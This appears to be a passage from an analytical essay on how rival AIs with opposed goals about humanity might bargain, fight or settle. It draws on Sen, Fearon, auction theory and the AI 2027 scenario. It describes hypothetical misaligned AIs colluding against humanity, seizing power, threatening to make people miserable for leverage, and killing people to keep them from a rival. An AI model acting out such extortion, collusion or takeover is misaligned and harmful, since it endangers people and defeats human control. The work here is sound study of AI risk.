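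An AI can also satisfy its goal by making substitute people. Suppose B keeps all eight billion living people and A makes ten billion digital copies. With α at 0.5, A scores 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6, in billions. A no longer needs the living people, but what happens to them still affects its score. If B doesn't regard the copies as people, it scores 8, the most it could get from the living population. If B regards them as people in the wrong condition, its score falls to 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3.

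Assuming a score of 0 for the empty world is also unsafe, because an AI with a goal about particular people might want them alive whatever their condition. If it scores the empty world at −d, its minimum share falls to (α − d)/(1 + α). With α at 0.5 and d at 0.2, that is 20% instead of 33%. If d is as large as α, the AI never prefers an empty world to people in its rival's hands. At the opposite extreme, the contentment AI that wants only that nobody feels bad gains nothing from a contented person. Its outside weight is therefore in effect infinite, and it would prefer no people to a single restless one.

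People could also remain as they are, in neither AI's preferred condition. If neither AI minds that, this outcome also scores 0. An AI with less than its minimum share would then be indifferent between people being left alone and there being no people.

Finally, the scores are linear. Suppose instead that each additional person on its own side is worth less to an AI than the one before, so that A's score is √x − α(1 − x). With α at 0.5, A's minimum share drops from 33% to about 17%. Even when α is 1.2, an even split gives each AI √0.5 − 0.6, or about 0.1, and both prefer it to an empty world. The result for weights above 1 therefore holds for AIs that value each additional person on their own side as much as the one before, but not for all AIs with strong objections.

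### Two readers and one book

A border gives each AI complete control of its own side. The economist Amartya Sen found a difficulty with arrangements like this while thinking about human freedom. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) describes two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
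|---|---|---|
| Best | nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it than let it influence Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

Suppose each of them decides what he reads. Prude would choose not to read the book and Lewd would choose to read it, so Lewd reads it. Yet both would have preferred that Prude read it instead. Society would override Prude's choice about his own reading by making him read the book, and Lewd's by locking it away.

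Sen proved that the difficulty is general. No rule can always identify a best outcome if it must work for every combination of preferences, never choose an outcome when everyone prefers another, and give each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. The last condition grants very little freedom, which is why the result troubled liberals.

In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd each care more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves. With invented numbers, Prude loses 1 point if he reads the book and 2 if Lewd does, while Lewd gains 1 point if he reads it and 2 if Prude does. If Prude minded his own reading more than Lewd's, he would rather Lewd read the book, and letting each decide for himself would no longer leave both worse off than if only Prude read it.

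The model of the two AIs behaves in a similar way. Suppose each AI holds half the population, α is 2, and each chooses whether to remake its own half or leave it alone. If both leave people alone, both score 0. Each can add 0.5 to its score by remaking its half, whatever the other does, but if both do so, each ends up with −0.5. When α is below 1, both AIs have positive scores after remaking their halves, so a border causes no such problem.

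One reply to Sen is that the readers could sign a contract. Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to, which both prefer to Lewd reading it. The blog post *Lewd and Prude* (Crooked Timber, 2009) objects that this brings in a third party, the state. If Lewd picks up a copy the following week, the state has to make him pay a penalty and be willing to imprison him if he refuses. Two AIs that had divided the world between them would have no state above them, so they would need some other way to make promises about their own sides binding.

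According to the website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung studied a version of Sen's paradox in which people can understand the same events differently, and found that individual rights could still conflict with unanimous preferences. So two AIs could have Sen's problem even if their concepts of people were very different. For example, one might see a computer full of happy uploads where the other sees only a computer.

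Sen's theorem is about rules for choosing an outcome, and doesn't predict what any two agents would do. The narrower point that applies to AIs is that a border between two of them can leave both worse off than another arrangement would, if each cares more about the other's side than about its own.

### Auctions in which the losers care who wins

A bidder who loses an auction may care who wins, though standard auction models assume otherwise. A firm that fails to buy a patent, for instance, will lose more sales if its closest competitor gets it than if a distant one does. The economists Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu show in *Strategic nonparticipation* (1996) that such bidders pay partly for the object and partly to keep it from someone else. Some do best by staying out of the market, though that doesn't protect them from the harm of a competitor winning.

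Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, take their main example from Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory after the Soviet Union broke up. Neither the United States nor Russia had much use for these old weapons, but both feared that another country would get them. Ukraine agreed to give them up and was, in effect, paid not to sell them. In 1994 the United States provided $350 million in economic aid, another $350 million for dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million.

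In their model, buyer i gains πᵢ from owning the object, and buyer j loses αᵢⱼ if i gets it. Everyone gets 0 if the seller keeps it. Suppose there are two buyers, each of whom values the object at 10 and would lose 15 if the other had it. The seller can sell it for up to 25, which is 10 for the object and 15 for keeping it from the rival. But each buyer would pay up to 15 for an assurance that nobody will get it, so the seller can make 30 by keeping it. If the harm were only 5, a sale would bring in 15 and keeping the object only 10.

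The seller therefore does better by keeping the object when the harm exceeds its value. For two equal buyers, this threshold corresponds to α = 1 in the two-AI model. With more buyers, the seller compares the object's value to one buyer with the total harm to all the others. Three buyers who each valued the object at 10 and would each lose 6 if a rival bought it would pay the seller to keep it. Similarly, three AIs with an outside weight of 0.6 could find no division of people that all of them preferred to an empty world.

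The seller gets these payments by threatening to give the object to a buyer's most feared rival if that buyer refuses to take part. Even buyers who will end up with nothing then have a reason to take part. Lu's *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* extends the analysis to a seller who may also be affected by who gets the object. Such a seller may physically destroy an unsold object, or threaten to destroy it if a buyer stays away.

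These results make it less strange that two AIs might both prefer a world in which neither has any people. The comparison is limited because the auction has one object and a seller who can keep it, while two AIs could divide billions of people between them, and there might be nobody who could withhold people from both. Selling nothing also hurts no one in the model, since missiles have no interest in the outcome, but people would have a great deal at stake.

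A single outside weight is a simplification too. In *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (1999), Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti give each buyer a separate payoff for every possible outcome, including the seller keeping the object. An AI could likewise have a different outside weight for each rival. The contentment AI might strongly object to the engagement AI having people, because the engagement AI keeps them restless, but hardly object to the approval AI having them, because its admirers are fairly cheerful.

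It may also be hard to tell how much harm a rival would do. When buyers in the 1996 model know what harm they would cause and the seller doesn't, the seller can only decide based on the average harm. It may sell to a buyer who does more harm than good, or refuse a sale that would have been beneficial on balance. In *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, Jehiel and Moldovanu note that ordinary auctions can be inefficient even when everyone knows everything, because the losers care who wins.

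An outside weight can resemble spite, which is a wish for a rival to do badly. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) gives a spiteful bidder the payoff (1 − s) × own payoff − s × rivals' payoffs. The bidder cares only about its own payoff when s is 0, and only about hurting the others when s is 1. When two AIs' payoffs are the shares x and 1 − x, this is the earlier formula with α = s/(1 − s), apart from a change of scale, so an outside weight of 0.5 corresponds to s = 1/3.

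The motives still lead to different behaviour. A spiteful bidder may stay in an auction it expects to lose, just to make the winner pay more. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) cites a 2003 finding by Morgan and colleagues that spite makes people bid more aggressively. The contentment AI would gain from its rival's expenses only if they left the rival with fewer people. If the engagement AI lost all interest in its users but they stayed restless, a spiteful AI would have what it wanted, while the contentment AI would be no better off.

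### Would an AI care about people it doesn't control?

Even if all of this is right, it may not often apply, because an AI may have no reason to care about people on the other side of a border. Training rewards a chatbot for its own users' reactions, and the chatbot loses no reward when someone who uses another company's chatbot has a bad day. An AI that learned exactly what training rewarded would want "my users" to approve and would have an outside weight near 0. It might compete for more users, but it would prefer almost any division to a world without people.

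The doubt is reasonable and is probably right about some AIs, such as Armstrong's AI that is content with its own galaxy. But an AI can't learn from ratings that its goal should stop at its own users, because everyone who rated its answers was a user. An AI that wanted "people" to approve would have behaved the same way and earned the same reward. If training favours goals that are simple to represent, as Ngo and colleagues suggest, it may favour the wider goal.

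Even that would not settle the matter, because "people approve" could mean at least two things. It could mean that as many people as possible approve, which is a counting goal with an outside weight of 0, or that nobody fails to approve, which makes everyone on the far side of the border a potential loss. Developers who train on both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings reward a model for pleasing people and penalise it for displeasing them. An AI could conceivably learn to dislike disapproval as well as to like approval, and apply both to people in general. Its outside weight would then depend on what the rival did, because the AI might not be bothered by people who had never heard of it but would be bothered by people whom the rival had taught to despise it.

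The developers' intentions could also matter. Armstrong argues that nobody would design a false-friendly AI on purpose, so it would come from a failed attempt to build a friendly one. The closer the attempt came to succeeding, the more dangerous the failure could be. Developers who want an AI to protect humanity are unlikely to want it to protect only its own customers. If they got the scope right but the idea of protection wrong, the AI would have a bad goal about everyone. An AI trained only to raise its ratings might therefore be less hostile to its rivals than one whose makers had tried harder to make it good. This conjecture goes further than Armstrong's argument.

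Conversations across the border could still give an AI with an outside weight of 0 a practical reason to interfere with its rival's people. A barrier that stopped all communication would remove this reason, but an AI that cared how the people behind the barrier lived would still have a reason to interfere.

Nobody has measured an outside weight in a real system, though existing methods could be adapted to do so. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to models' choices between pairs of outcomes. Researchers could include pairs that differ only in how another company's users live, and compare the effect with that of the same change for the model's own users. They could also ask each model whether it would prefer that a group of people live in a condition the model dislikes or not exist at all. The answers might reflect habits of speech instead of goals, but if a model consistently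 gave no weight to other systems' users, that would be some evidence for the doubt.

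## Could AIs with opposed goals about people reach a deal?

Two AIs that want opposite things for humanity could still have good reason not to fight, because fighting uses up resources they could have divided between them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two sides that have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

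The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, which here gives each side between $30 and $70. Fearon argues that such a range exists under very broad conditions, so anyone explaining a war has to explain why the sides didn't settle on a division inside it. They may have hidden how strong or determined they were, or been unable to trust each other to keep a deal. What they were fighting over might also have been impossible to divide, though Fearon finds that explanation less convincing.

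In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the argument to a conflict between humanity and AIs of roughly human-level power. Goldstein thinks there is a significant chance of war because the two sides would struggle to judge each other's strength and to make promises that hold. Some of Goldstein's reasons don't apply to a conflict between two AIs, and the sides in this model are dividing resources, not people.

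### How strong objections narrow the range

Unlike the two sides in the $100 example, two AIs with opposed goals about people might care a great deal about what the other does with its share. Extending the previous section's model of two AIs can show how this affects the bargaining range. The extension is an illustration and doesn't come from any study.

As before, AI A has a share x of the population and scores x − α(1 − x), where the outside weight α measures how strongly it objects to the way its rival's people live. Suppose the winner of a war takes everyone. A then scores 1 if it wins and −α if it loses. If A wins with probability p and the war costs each side c, then:

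A's average score from war = p − α(1 − p) − c

A prefers any share above p − c/(1 + α) to fighting. By the same reasoning, B prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + c/(1 + α). The bargaining range is therefore 2c/(1 + α) wide. The table shows the result for two equally strong AIs (p = 0.5) when c is 0.1.

| Outside weight (α) | Divisions that both AIs prefer to war | Width of the range |
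|---|---|---|
| 0 | A has between 40% and 60% | 0.2 |
| 1 | A has between 45% and 55% | 0.1 |
| 3 | A has between 47.5% and 52.5% | 0.05 |

The range narrows because a higher α widens the gap between winning and losing, which is 1 + α points, while the penalty for fighting stays at 0.1. But the range never closes, however strongly the AIs object to each other's plans, as long as fighting carries some penalty for them.

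An AI can prefer a division to war and still be dissatisfied with it. With α at 3, an even split gives each AI a score of −1 and war gives it −1.1, so both would prefer a world without people to either outcome. The range also favours the stronger side, because it is centred on p. If A has a 90% chance of winning and α is 1, A will insist on at least 85% of the people.

A war would probably also kill people, which in this model gives the AIs another reason to settle only when α is below 1. If the war kills a fraction k of the population and the winner takes the survivors, the width of the range becomes (2c + k(1 − α))/(1 + α). If a fifth of all people die, the range doubles to 0.4 when α is 0, because every death is a person the winner could have had. When α is 1, the deaths don't change the width. When α is 3, the width is negative, so no division is better than war for both AIs. Each AI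 minds people living in its rival's condition so much that the deaths would benefit it more if it lost than they would hurt it if it won.

Even then, the two AIs can do better than war. If they are equally strong, fighting gives each an average score of −0.9. If neither minds how people live now, they could agree to leave everybody alone and both score 0. Each would still be tempted to break the agreement by taking some people for itself, as in the version of Sen's paradox in which each AI remakes its own half.

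### Disagreeing about who would win

Even when a bargaining range exists, two sides that are both too confident of winning can't agree on a deal. In the $100 example, if each side were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. The two AIs in the illustration can still reach a deal if they are somewhat overconfident, as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 100% plus the width of the range. If each AI thinks it has a 53% chance, the total is 106%, which leaves room for a deal when α is 1 but not when it is 3.

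Fearon gives the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example of such a disagreement. Russia's leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own recently reformed army. It was willing to compromise, so it might have gained by telling Russia what it knew. But Russia would have had no reason to believe a simple claim that Japan was stronger than it looked, and revealing its plans in detail would have made the war harder for Japan to win.

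This kind of secrecy may matter less than it seems. If leaders learned about an enemy's strength from its refusal to back down, they should sometimes conclude that their own chances are worse than they thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, and suggested that limits on leaders' reasoning may explain more disagreements about strength than secret information does.

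Goldstein gives several reasons why AIs and humans would misjudge each other. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. AIs and humans have never fought before, and biological weapons might be useless against AIs. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently, and many people may assume that an AI could never be a serious opponent. Some of these reasons are weaker for two AIs, which would run on similar hardware and think at similar speeds. If developers trained them by similar methods, they might also interpret evidence similarly. But they too would have no earlier wars to learn from, and each could have abilities that the other had never seen it use.

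An AI could also lie about its outside weight. With p at 0.5 and c at 0.1, an AI with an α of 0 would accept as little as 40% of the people, while one with an α of 3 would demand at least 47.5%. An AI can therefore get a better deal by exaggerating how strongly it objects. But if its rival suspects a bluff and offers 42%, an AI whose α really is 3 will fight. Paperclip makers could lie only about their strength and the costs of war, not about how much they minded each other's paperclips.

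### Can people be divided?

The AIs would be bargaining over billions of people, so they could divide them up, even though no one person can be drugged into bliss and kept restless at the same time. Rivals have often found ways to share things that seemed indivisible. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who drew lots for construction contracts, and the sale of Louisiana and Alaska to the United States. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. In principle the candidates could have alternated, perhaps with three years for one and one year for the other. Presumably nobody suggested this because it would have broken too many conventions, rather than because a throne can't be shared that way.

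The simplest way to share people is to divide the population. Because people differ, two AIs with different goals might each get more than half of what they want. For example, suppose the most talkative half of humanity would provide 80% of all conversation, and the other half is easier to keep content. The engagement AI could take the talkers and the contentment AI the rest. Brian Tomasik gives numbers for a similar compromise in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay about deep ecologists and animal welfarists. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, each can expect 50 points out of 100 from fighting. But the welfarists could instead remove 60% of suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the bigger animals don't depend on. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this at about 60 points.

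Under some goals, half a population is worth much less than half as much as the whole. Tomasik describes an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size, so half the matter in the universe gives it only a quarter of the value. An approval AI might be similar if it cared mainly about getting close to unanimity. Suppose its score is x², where x is its share of the population, and it doesn't mind its rival having the rest. Half the population gives it 0.25. A war that it has an even chance of winning, and that lowers its score by 0.1 either way, gives it 0.4 on average. It would need 63% of the people to do as well by agreement. An equally strong rival with the same kind of goal would also need 63%, so no split would give both of them as much as they expect from war. Tomasik thinks that agents with increasing returns like these are rare.

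The AIs might also be able to take turns. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, imagines two people who could achieve much more on a Sunday afternoon by working together, but each would slightly rather work alone on their own project than help with the other's. If the choice comes up every week, they can alternate between the two projects. Two AIs could do the same with one group of people if their goals allowed for turns and each could undo what the other had done.

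If the Sunday choice comes up only once, the two people can toss a coin, or one can pay the other by donating to the other's favourite charity. Ord shows that payment usually works better than a coin toss. Compensation would also suit an AI with several goals. One that cared somewhat about people but mainly about physics might give up its claim to the people in return for enough energy to run its particle colliders. An AI that cared only about the approval of particular living people would be much harder to compensate, since galaxies would be useful to it only for protecting those people or keeping them alive longer.

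Payment isn't always necessary, even between directly opposed sides. Ord imagines Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two gun donations together as worth $500 to their own cause, and should agree if they think a dollar given to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to that cause. Similarly, if the approval AI and a rival that wanted people to distrust it were each running a thousand data centres to reverse the other's influence on the same people, both could close them and use the electricity for something else.

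The AIs could also use substitute people. Tomasik suggests that some ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals whose suffering switches off when a predator eats them, or simulations of wild animals that leave out the suffering. An AI might similarly agree to make simulations that talk like restless people but feel nothing. This would satisfy both AIs unless the contentment AI suspected that the simulations felt something, or the engagement AI thought that talking to them didn't count.

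Offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, although Tomasik notes that they are more willing to exchange one sacred value for another. An AI that learned from human writing might imitate this human reaction, but an AI with a fixed numerical goal would have no reason to take offence at an offer.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that indivisibility alone can't explain a war, even when the sides truly can't share what they are fighting over. A war gives each side some probability of winning the whole prize, but destroys some of the prize's value. A lottery with the same probabilities would destroy nothing, so both sides should prefer it. In the example of the approval AI that wants unanimity, a fair lottery is worth 0.5 to each AI, compared with the 0.4 each expects from war.

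A lottery would settle the dispute only if the loser accepted the result. Powell compares this to two firms in a contract dispute. Arbitration is cheaper than going to court and gives them about the same chance of winning, but it achieves nothing if the loser can go to court afterwards or ignore the ruling. An AI that had lost all of humanity in a lottery would still have its weapons, whereas one that had lost a war might not. So even if people can't be divided between the AIs, a deal depends on whether the AIs could bind themselves to it.

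### Keeping a promise about people

Two sides can fail to reach a deal even if they know everything about each other. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Countries are in a similar position when striking first gives a large enough advantage. In the illustration, no division of people is stable if attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises an AI's chance of winning by more than the width of the bargaining range. The range is 20 percentage points wide when α is 0, but only 5 when α is 3.

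Fast changes in strength can cause the same problem. Suppose A will soon be much stronger than B. A can promise to be generous later, but B knows that A will then be able to demand more, so B may do better by attacking first. Powell shows that fighting becomes unavoidable when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could secure by force. For the two AIs, a sudden shift in p larger than the width of the range would therefore lead to war, provided that they care about the future almost as much as the present and that the losses from war recur in every period. The width of the range limits how much overconfidence, first-strike advantage or change in strength a deal can survive. An AI's objections to its rival's people don't eliminate the range, but they make each of these three more likely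 to prevent a deal.

Goldstein expects the balance of power between AIs and humanity to shift because AIs improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may learn to improve themselves. Between two AIs, only changes in relative strength matter. If both improve at the same rate, they stay evenly matched, but if one makes a breakthrough that the other can't copy, each side's chance of winning a conflict could change within days. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational agents may be able to keep bargaining through gradual shifts, which makes sudden ones the greater danger. The side gaining strength might also avoid being attacked by giving some of that strength away. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains too. A rising AI could similarly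 hand over computing power to its rival.

A concession can change the balance of power between the two sides. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. People could have similar strategic importance while they still ran power stations and armies. An AI that gave its rival a hundred million engineers and soldiers, because it didn't much care about their state of mind, might be weaker in the next negotiation. Once robots did all the work, giving up people would no longer have this effect.

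Even if both AIs wanted to keep their promises, a deal about people could be hard to check. Ord says moral trades require two kinds of trust. One is factual trust, the belief that the other side is doing what it promised. Friends can ask to see receipts for donations, and strangers can put money into escrow, which they forfeit if they cheat. An AI could fairly easily count the people on the far side of a border. It would have much more difficulty telling whether its rival was making them a little more restless through what they read, or running secret copies of them in a data centre.

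Counterfactual trust is each side's belief that the other wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. If the engagement AI asks for a galaxy in return for leaving a million people undisturbed, the contentment AI has to judge whether the engagement AI ever intended to disturb them. Agreeing might also encourage the engagement AI to threaten people it would otherwise have left alone. Ord thinks contract law can't help with this problem, which is smallest when a deal is short or the parties know each other's character. A permanent settlement between two newly built AIs would meet neither condition.

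Distance would make checking harder still. Tomasik calculates that representatives from the edges of our supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across, would need about 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, and the decisions would take about as long to travel back. Whoever controlled a distant galaxy could destroy any inspectors who arrived. Tomasik suggests settling everything before the first probes leave, or putting members of every faction in each galaxy so that they can watch each other. These problems would matter little to an AI that cared only about its own people, but an AI with a goal about everyone everywhere would count a broken promise in another galaxy as a loss, even if the AI learned of it a hundred million years later.

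Guarding against broken promises also takes resources. Powell points out that many models of war leave out the resources needed to stay armed. If defending a settlement forever would take more resources than a war is likely to use up or destroy, a state may prefer to fight now and remove the threat. Two AIs that expected to guard a border for billions of years would have to make the same comparison, and would have a strong reason to look for a way to keep the peace without guards.

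### Two fictional deals

In AI 2027, two misaligned AIs with somewhat different goals settle their rivalry by having a new AI replace them both. Agent-5, the leading American AI, and DeepCent-2, its Chinese counterpart, first agree to support each other's interests against humanity. Later they propose a public treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want everyone to flourish. Consensus-1 actually inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs and has no rival.

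A note in the scenario explains why neither side would need to trust the other. As the replacement proceeds, more and more of each side's computers run a successor that is bound to uphold the deal. A side that breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight that 30% of its own computers as well as everything the other side has. Secret data centres would also be risky, because the successor would hunt for them. The method requires the ability to give a superintelligent AI exactly the intended goals and to check that the other side is really installing that AI. According to AI 2027, the first is impossible today but easy once somebody has worked out how to align such systems.

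The AI Futures Project, which also produced that story, describes two deals in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In the first, two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, join forces by running hundreds of thousands of copies of both throughout a Chinese AI company. Each would prefer to cooperate for a while and then seize power alone, but neither becomes strong enough, and they continue to need each other.

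Agent-4 and Deep-2 then negotiate with Elara-3, an American AI that has the goals its developers intended. The two misaligned AIs care little about Earth, so they offer to leave it to Elara-3 in exchange for most of space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and stronger political backing. Although the two would probably lose a war against Elara-3 and the United States, Elara-3 accepts only 25%, partly because a war would cause death and destruction and partly because it doesn't want to risk losing everything.

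Elara-3 would lose more from a war than its opponents would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 60% chance of winning and an outside weight of 0. If war reduces the value of its expected outcome by 0.1, it will insist on at least half of what is at stake. If it cares so much about the casualties that the reduction is 0.4, it will accept as little as 20%. Caring about people can therefore weaken an AI's bargaining position against a rival that doesn't.

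This deal also relies on a new AI called Consensus-1, but building enough special chips to run it takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips and rely on inspections and surveillance. They then reconnect the chips and fit large computing centres with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm nobody is training new AIs there. Even after Consensus-1 takes over, the AIs are only fairly sure they have given it the right goals. In a note to the story, the author writes that the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war instead. The author found it hard to predict which outcome was more likely, and chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to work out. The author was also surprised to end up with a successor AI again, and couldn't tell whether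 this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination.

Neither story has rival AIs whose main goals are about people. Agent-4 and Deep-2 can leave Earth to Elara-3 because they want other things, much as the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI can draw a border. If Deep-2 had wanted everyone to live in a particular way, Earth would have been the hardest thing for it to give up. In AI 2027, only one of the partners shows any sign of wanting something from people, so the two don't have opposed goals about people.

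A successor would also have to combine such goals, and the obvious method, maximising a weighted sum of A's and B's scores, works badly in the model of two AIs. If A's score has even slightly more weight, the sum is highest when A gets every person, so B would never agree to it. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same total, and when α is above 1 the total would be higher with no people at all. With diminishing returns, the weighted sum could favour giving each AI some of the people. Otherwise the AIs would need the other design that AI 2027 mentions, a successor bound to obey a treaty. The treaty could specify who gets which people, but A and B would first have to agree on whether a simulation counts as a person and how much each may influence what the other's people think.

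## What would the rivalry mean for the people involved?

Two AIs with opposed goals about people could harm those people without going to war with each other. Each might use people to put pressure on the other, or change people so that they were no longer useful to the other. People could also benefit if the AIs had to compete for their goodwill. Nobody has observed these effects in a rivalry between powerful AIs. The evidence about goodwill comes mostly from economic models and small experiments, and the other claims rest on argument.

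### Threats

If an AI cares how people live, a rival can threaten those people to get concessions from it. The Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrates this with Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. Both sides of a trade can agree that it left the world no worse, but after a threat Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

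Similarly, the engagement AI could threaten to make a billion people miserable unless the contentment AI handed over half its computers. The threat wouldn't work on a paperclip maker that was indifferent to people, because their misery wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips it could make. But an indifferent AI would be well placed to make such threats itself, because it wouldn't care what happened to its hostages.

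How much people would suffer depends on what the threatened AI cares about. A rival might pressure the approval AI by threatening to teach people to despise it, which might hardly hurt those people. An AI that cares about suffering, including one with exactly the values its developers intended, gives its rivals a reason to threaten suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that those with the best values may be the least willing to make threats themselves. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

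A threat works only if the other side believes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engagement AI demands resources worth 5 points to it, and that carrying out its threat would use up 1 point. Once the contentment AI has refused, the engagement AI would only lose by carrying out the threat, so the contentment AI has a reason to refuse. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill describes how a group could get around this by modifying itself, or binding itself in some other way, so that it would carry out the threat regardless. In the example, the engagement AI gains on average from such a commitment if the contentment AI gives in more than one time in six.

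Even rare threats could do enormous damage if it is easier to create terrible lives than enough good lives to make up for them. For instance, suppose one person's misery outweighs the happiness of 100 others, and every life takes the same amount of resources. Using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would then cancel out the good done by using the other 99% for happy lives. An AI might not need to hold any living people to make a threat. If its rival cared about simulated people, the AI could threaten to create some and make them suffer.

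Carrying out threats is wasteful, so two AIs that can make binding agreements might agree never to threaten each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. An AI that didn't care about people would gain nothing from a ban on threatening them and would lose a way to get resources. The contentment AI could offer it resources to accept the ban, but that would look much like giving in to a threat.

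### Keeping people from a rival

An AI that was losing a contest over people might kill them to keep them from its rival, as retreating armies have burned crops to keep them from the enemy. In the model of two AIs, an AI with too small a share of the population prefers a world without people. An AI about to lose everyone to its rival would score −α, compared with 0 for an empty world. Even a slight objection to its rival's plans would then give it a reason to kill everyone as its last act, unless it also valued people being alive in any condition.

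The winning AI could keep the loser from destroying humanity by leaving it enough people that it would prefer humanity to survive, if the two AIs' objections were mild enough to allow such a division. This would reward the losing AI for being able to destroy humanity, so both AIs would have a reason to acquire that ability early.

Isolating people would be less drastic. To stop the engagement AI from starting conversations across the border, the contentment AI might cut all communication with the other side. Its people would survive, but they would lose touch with any friends and relatives there.

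An AI could also make people's attitudes permanent, so that a rival couldn't change them by persuasion or conquest. Moorhouse and MacAskill's list of obstacles to a very good future includes ideas so infectious that merely considering one makes a person likely to adopt it. Such ideas might also discourage further change and be impossible to escape. A rival would give an AI an extra reason to spread them, and to do so before people had much time to think, though the essay isn't about AIs protecting people's attitudes from rival AIs.

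Permanent attitudes might make war less likely. Suppose two equally strong AIs each hold half the population, neither can change the other's people, and a war lowers each AI's score by 0.1. Peace gives each a score of 0.5 − 0.5α, where α is how strongly each AI objects to the other's people. If the winner of a war kills the loser's people, then before the 0.1 loss the winner scores 0.5 and the loser scores −0.5α. Fighting therefore gives each an average of 0.25 − 0.25α − 0.1, which is better than peace only if α is above 1.4. With weaker objections, the AIs would leave each other's people alone, and those people would be safe but unable to change their minds.

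This method wouldn't suit an approval AI that wanted people to approve of it freely. A rival with better technology might also be able to reverse a change that one AI believes is permanent.

### Competing for people's favour

An AI that wants freely given approval has to earn it, and a rival gives people an alternative if it fails. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much people might benefit from such a contest. In its example, a doctor chooses among medical AIs from different drug companies. Each AI wants patients to get good treatment but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own company's drugs. Because each bias favours a different company, the biases cancel out when the AIs' goals are averaged.

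The general condition is that the user's goals are approximately a weighted sum of the AIs' goals, with no negative weights. Suppose the doctor tries all the AIs and then uses only the best. If the best one still gives poor advice, ideal advice would raise the weighted sum, so at least one AI would prefer it too. That AI has a reason to win the doctor over by offering better advice. In equilibrium, the doctor therefore does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned AI.

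Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is realistic by using 100 variations of a prompt to create AIs that rated films. The best weighted combination matched people's average ratings with over 70% less error than any single AI. But the condition fails if every AI wants people to give up the same thing. In the earlier example of the 16-hour day, if two AIs each wanted more hours of conversation, no combination of their goals with positive weights would value time with friends. The theory also assumes that users draw correct conclusions from what the AIs tell them and act on those conclusions perfectly, which would be hard for people dealing with AIs that can out-persuade experts.

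When AIs compete over many users, how well the users are served can depend on whether each AI may treat them differently. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, assume that each AI's goal is a sum of parts, one per user, and that each user's goals are a weighted sum of the AIs' parts about that user. If the AIs can tailor their behaviour to each user, competition serves everyone well. If they must behave the same way towards everyone, they may tell nobody anything useful, because information that helps one user might lead another to do something an AI dislikes. A wish for as many admirers as possible can be split up by user, but a wish for unanimous approval can't, because the value of one person's approval then depends on how many others approve.

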